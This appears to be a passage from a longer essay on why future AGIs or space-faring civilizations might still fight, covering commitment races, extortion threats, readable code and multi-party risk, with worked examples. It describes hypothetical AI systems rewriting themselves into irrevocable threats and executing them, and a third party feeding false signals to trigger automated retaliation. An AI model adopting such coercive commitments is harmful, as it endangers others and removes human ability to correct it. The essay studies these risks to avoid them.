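*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that even parties who can write and enforce any contract may do best by taking a calculated risk of war, for instance by seizing something and presenting it as an accomplished fact. If the parties have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given dispute turns into a war is partly a matter of chance. If that is right, even parties that understood each other well would face some risk of war each year.

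In 2022 Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni applied this kind of reasoning to AGIs. An AGI might fight because it loses nothing by its own standards. If everyone involved loses something by fighting, AGIs will fight only if they lack the ability to avoid it or fail to use that ability. Very capable systems would plausibly have the ability, but it is less clear whether they would use it, since they might have bound themselves to a course of action before they became so capable.

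### Whether both sides would lose

A large nuclear attack could cost the attacker its own country, but Alice only has to mistreat animals on land she already owns.

The difference shows up in how sure a threatener has to be of getting its way. Let *g* be what it gains if the target pays and *c* what it loses by carrying out the threat. If it is committed to following through, making the threat is worthwhile when the chance of payment is greater than

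$$\frac{c}{g+c}.$$

| Threatener | Cost of carrying out the threat, compared with the gain | Chance of payment it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear state facing retaliation | 1,000 times as large | 99.9 percent |
| Alice with her $500 button | Half as large | 33 percent |
| A party that can cause suffering very cheaply | One hundredth as large | 1 percent |

A party that can cause suffering with very few resources could threaten 100 targets, carry out its threats against the 98 that refuse, and still gain more than it spent from the two that give in. Nothing in the nuclear record resembles this strategy, but Fearon's argument does not rule it out, because the party may not know in advance which two will give in.

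Distance doesn't protect Bob either. A missile has to reach its target, but what Alice does to animals hurts Bob's interests wherever it happens, as long as he cares how they are treated.

The best reply is that almost anyone who wants something can be hurt in a similar way. If Alice deplores something that Bob can produce, he could threaten in return to create it, and then both would stand to lose. But if her only aim is to fill space with some favorite object, she might not care what Bob does in his own territory, so he would have to threaten to attack hers. Bob may also refuse to do anything terrible, even in retaliation, and if Alice knows this, his counterthreat won't deter her.

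Alice's civilization would probably contain many people, or many AI systems, with views of their own. If many of them also hated the cruelty, she would lose far more by carrying out the threat than the resources it used up. But this protection depends on how much dissent her civilization allows, and it would be absent if Alice were a single AI with one settled goal.

### Retaliation across light-years

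A civilization spread over 100 star systems would be hard to disarm even if it did not hide its weapons the way nuclear states hide their submarines. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying the weapons in each system, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. With 1,000 systems, that chance would fall to about one in 23,000.

The attacker would also be working from old information. Light from a target 100 light-years away shows it as it was a century ago, and a weapon would need at least another century to get there. By then the defender would have had at least 200 years to move whatever the attacker was aiming at.

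An advantage to attacking first can cause war even between rivals who both prefer peace. Fearon points out that two gunslingers cannot learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, because the loser of the first exchange does not survive to the next. In his model, no peaceful division holds if attacking first, compared with being attacked first, improves a side's chance of winning by more than the combined cost of the war. Suppose a side wins 80 percent of the time if it attacks first and 20 percent if it is attacked, and war costs each side a fifth of the prize. The advantage is then 60 points and the combined cost is 40, so every agreement breaks down. If dispersal cuts the advantage to 20 points, agreements can hold because the advantage is smaller than the combined cost.

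Some effects of distance favor the attacker. A weapon traveling 100 light-years at 99.9 percent of the speed of light, if anyone could build one, would arrive about five weeks after the first light from its launch. Help from the next star system would probably take years. The defender also might not know whom to blame, because a dark object could have changed course decades earlier.

Retaliation would also be slow, arriving about two centuries after the attacker launched. A government that discounted the future by 3 percent a year would count a loss that far off at about 0.3 percent of its full size. At 0.01 percent a year, it would count the loss almost in full. Human governments rarely plan even 50 years ahead, but AI systems that expect to last for millions of years might plan for losses two centuries away.

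On balance, dispersal seems to make secure retaliation easier than it has ever been for a nuclear state. Dispersal helps much less against a threat that Alice can carry out at home, because she can hurt Bob without disarming him.

### Commitment races

Governments with nuclear weapons have had great trouble making their threats believable. This has had an unnoticed benefit, because they also find it hard to commit themselves irrevocably to something foolish. An AI system might be able to overcome this difficulty by rewriting itself so that it could not back down.

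A *commitment race* is a contest to make a binding commitment before the other side does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, discusses agents that look only at the consequences of their choices from now on and ignore how those choices came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who will probably give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

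Suppose two civilizations, A and B, will one day have to divide 100 uninhabited star systems. Each can wait and negotiate, or commit now to fighting a ruinous war if it gets fewer than 80.

| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50 for A, 50 for B | 20 for A, 80 for B |
| A commits | 80 for A, 20 for B | −100 for both |

If A knew that B had committed, it would settle for 20. But commitments take time to discover, so A has to guess. Let *q* be the chance that B has already committed. Committing is better for A when

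$$80(1-q) - 100q > 50(1-q) + 20q,$$

which means when *q* is below 20 percent. B reasons in the same way. In the balanced outcome, where neither can gain by changing its habits, each commits one time in five. In 4 percent of cases both do, and both then carry out a threat that neither wanted to carry out.

If each side loses 1,000 in a clash instead of 100, the threshold falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent, and both sides commit in fewer than one case in a thousand. A larger shared loss therefore makes both sides more cautious, much as it does between nuclear states. That result assumes that both sides have thought carefully about what the other might do, but in a race, the side that stops thinking first has an advantage.

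Kokotajlo's own example doesn't depend on greed. Two AGIs think about bargaining for a while, and each then changes itself so that it will heavily punish anyone who tries to bully it, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the two meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

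The star systems show how this could happen. Suppose A values every system equally, while B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they claim a total of 117 systems when there are only 100. Each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war over all the systems because they disagree about 17 of them.

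Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may fail to choose better commitments even if they see this coming. They would all gain if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by committing early, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that an AGI could bind itself simply by altering its code, that some AGIs might be harder to retaliate against than people are, and that they might not expect to live among others who would punish weakness. Such fights also do happen among people, especially where there is no government.

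Kokotajlo thinks the danger extends to parties that never communicate, if each can work out what the other would do and adjusts to it. "First" then means first in a chain of reasoning rather than first in time. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because nobody knows whether real agents could predict one another that well. He described his post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that it had stood the test of time.

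*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, is more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author first argued that a superintelligence could escape the race by refusing to simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and then claimed only that the method could keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Even that would be valuable, because if A and B had each committed to fight only over the 17 disputed systems, they would at worst lose those 17.

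A waiting period might also help. Each party would announce its commitment but could withdraw it after seeing the others', so the parties would discover clashing commitments before any became binding. But all of them would have to accept the waiting period, and they might then compete to hold out longest before withdrawing.

### Parties that can read each other's code

If AI systems could inspect each other's software, they would not have to guess at intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In his version, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays everything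 else. The two programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a different program, because the other's program would betray it.

Readable code can help either the threatener or the target. If Alice can see that Bob's program never pays, she gains nothing by threatening him. But if Bob's program reads hers, finds an unbreakable commitment and chooses the response that is then least harmful to him, he pays her. The outcome depends on which of them adjusts to the other. The research agenda lists the effect of transparency on commitment races as an open question. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday machine before it is finished, but the rival has less reason to build one if nobody is watching.

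Readable code could also solve part of Fearon's problem with private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that, under certain conditions, agents can reach efficient agreements if they can reveal what they know on condition that the other side doesn't exploit it. All of this assumes that the program an agent displays is the one that controls its actions. Bob cannot see whether Alice has a second system that would overrule the first.

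A serious drawback of never paying is that anyone who makes a threat anyway will carry it out. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin suggests giving in some of the time, but rarely enough that making threats is unprofitable. For example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and needs him to pay more than a third of the time to profit on average. If she can see that he pays only 30 percent of the time, she can expect to lose $50 by threatening him. This deters her as well as always refusing would, and if she threatens him anyway, he has a 30 percent chance of avoiding the threatened harm.

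The same approach lets two sides that disagree about what is fair still reach agreement often. Suppose A demands 67 star systems and B thinks 50 would be fair. B can accept slightly less than 75 percent of the time, so that A gains nothing on average by demanding more than 50. Negotiations then fail about a quarter of the time, whereas they would always fail if B refused every unfair demand. If A demanded 52, they would fail only about 4 percent of the time.

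Refusing threats often enough to make them unprofitable is probably the best available answer to commitment races, but it helps Bob least when Alice would lose little by carrying out her threat, which is when he most needs help. If she would lose only a hundredth of what she hopes to gain, Bob can give in no more than 1 percent of the time, which is hardly different from never giving in. If she would profit from carrying it out, no rate of refusal will deter her. It is also unclear whether Bob should change his idea of fairness after many failed negotiations. Changing it would let others wear him down by being stubborn, but keeping it would let the failures continue.

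Some opponents do not respond to incentives. Samin compares them to stones, and says it is sensible to get out of the way if doing so has no effect on how many stones come. This is harder to apply to a machine that ignores incentives because somebody built it that way, expecting its targets to give in. The target then has to judge the machine's history as well as its behavior, and a clever builder would try to hide that history.

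Two other proposals aim to make executed threats less harmful. With a *surrogate goal*, Bob sincerely adopts an additional, harmless concern so that Alice threatens that instead of the animals. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under the original method, however the bargaining turns out.

### Mistakes when nobody can stop the response

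Better information should reduce false alarms. Future parties could test their warning software on millions of simulated attacks and harmless events, which no government could do with Petrov and his colleagues. Distance might also help by giving them more time to check an alarm. A president has minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, but a civilization whose retaliation would take a century to arrive loses almost nothing by checking for another year.

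Automatic execution takes away some of that protection. A threat that is believable because nobody can stop it also can't be stopped when the alarm is false. Suppose a warning system raises one convincing false alarm every 1,000 years, and a skeptical reviewer catches 99 out of 100. A mistaken execution then happens about once in 100,000 years. Without the reviewer, the warning system would have to be 100 times more reliable to keep the rate that low. Otherwise, a mistaken execution happens once in 1,000 years.

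AI systems might well become that reliable, but they would have weaknesses that a group of officers does not. Copies of the same program will all make the same mistake about an ambiguous signal, whereas officers may disagree. If the code is public, a third party could search it for a false signal that would trigger the program, and so start a war between two others.

A commitment could also remain in force after the circumstances it was written for have changed. Ten thousand years later, a program instructed to respond to "an attack" might have to determine whether some new technology counts as one. Human institutions deal with such changes by reinterpreting old promises, but an unbreakable commitment is supposed to prevent reinterpretation. A party could keep some ability to reinterpret its commitment by building in an independent check and a long delay. This would make its threat slightly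 less credible, but judging by the deterrence inequality, the threat would often still be enough to deter an attack.

### A hundred parties instead of two

The Cold War had two main antagonists, and today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, most of which have no quarrel that could lead to nuclear war. A future with many independent civilizations would have far more. With *N* parties, the number of pairs is *N*(*N* − 1)/2, so 100 parties form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of an executed threat, the chance of at least one somewhere is

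$$1-(1-0.000001)^{4950} \approx 0.5\%.$$

| Parties | Pairs | Chance of an executed threat in a year | Chance in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0001 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 9 | 36 | 0.004 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 percent | 99.3 percent |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 39 percent | practically certain |

Two parties could face a risk so low that they would almost certainly live in peace for 1,000 years. Among 100 parties with the same risk per pair, someone would almost inevitably carry out a threat in that time. To keep the total yearly risk at 0.5 percent, the risk per pair would have to be about 100 times lower among 1,000 parties than among 100.

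The calculation exaggerates the danger in some ways. Many pairs would have nothing to fight over, and some would be too far apart to exchange more than one message in 1,000 years. Their risks would also not be independent, since a shared legal system could lower them all at once and a shared software flaw could raise them all.

An executed threat between two of 100 parties would also leave the other 98 alive. Any one party's yearly risk of being involved is 99 in a million, or about one in 10,000. That is a much better prospect than a nuclear war offers humanity. It is more reassuring to someone who cares mainly about the survival of most parties than to someone who cares mainly about the suffering that the worst threats would create, for whom the others' survival makes up for very little.

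### Surviving onlookers

If a threatener ruined one party, the other 98 would see it. Unlike the survivor of an all-out nuclear war, the threatener could still have dozens of others to convince that its threats are credible.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* compares this to organized crime, where carrying out a threat may win a gangster respect and make his next threat more believable, but can also make others hostile. Baumann expects the effects on reputation to be bad for the threatener in most cases, but says this is far from clear.

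Whether Alice gains by pressing her button depends on how many onlookers stop trading with her. Suppose, using invented figures, that pressing it costs her $500 and 98 others look on. Each onlooker either becomes more likely to pay her later, which is worth $200 to her on average, or stops trading with her, which costs her $300. If they all keep trading, she gains about $19,000. She loses money only if at least 39 of them stop.

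Getting 39 parties to act together is hard. Each would give up its own gains from trade, so it would rather leave the punishing to others. Because of light-speed delays, some would also hear about the threat centuries after the rest. But each has a reason to take part, since it might be Alice's next target. The technology that lets Alice bind herself would also let them bind themselves to a contract that automatically cuts off trade with anyone who carries out such a threat, so they wouldn't have to decide each time.

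Targets may also resist to show onlookers that they are hard to subdue. Fearon suggests that small nations such as Finland, or peoples such as the Chechens, have fought losing wars against much stronger opponents partly for this reason. Bob might refuse Alice's demand for the same reason, even though refusing is worse for him in this one case. If both are trying to impress onlookers, each has a reason to stand firm that is unrelated to their dispute, and Alice is more likely to end up carrying out her threat.

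Readable code might remove the need to build a reputation through action. If everyone can see from Alice's code that she would carry out her threats, she proves nothing by doing so. Likewise, Bob has no need to demonstrate that he never gives in to threats if everyone can see it in his code. Carrying out a threat would then not improve Alice's reputation, and onlookers could still punish her for it.

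Whether they would bother depends on what she threatens. Nearly every government has reason to fear the use of nuclear weapons, so a state that broke the norm against using them would worry almost all the others. But if Alice threatens to harm animals, and most of the onlookers care as little about animals as she does, they may see no reason to give up a profitable trading partner.
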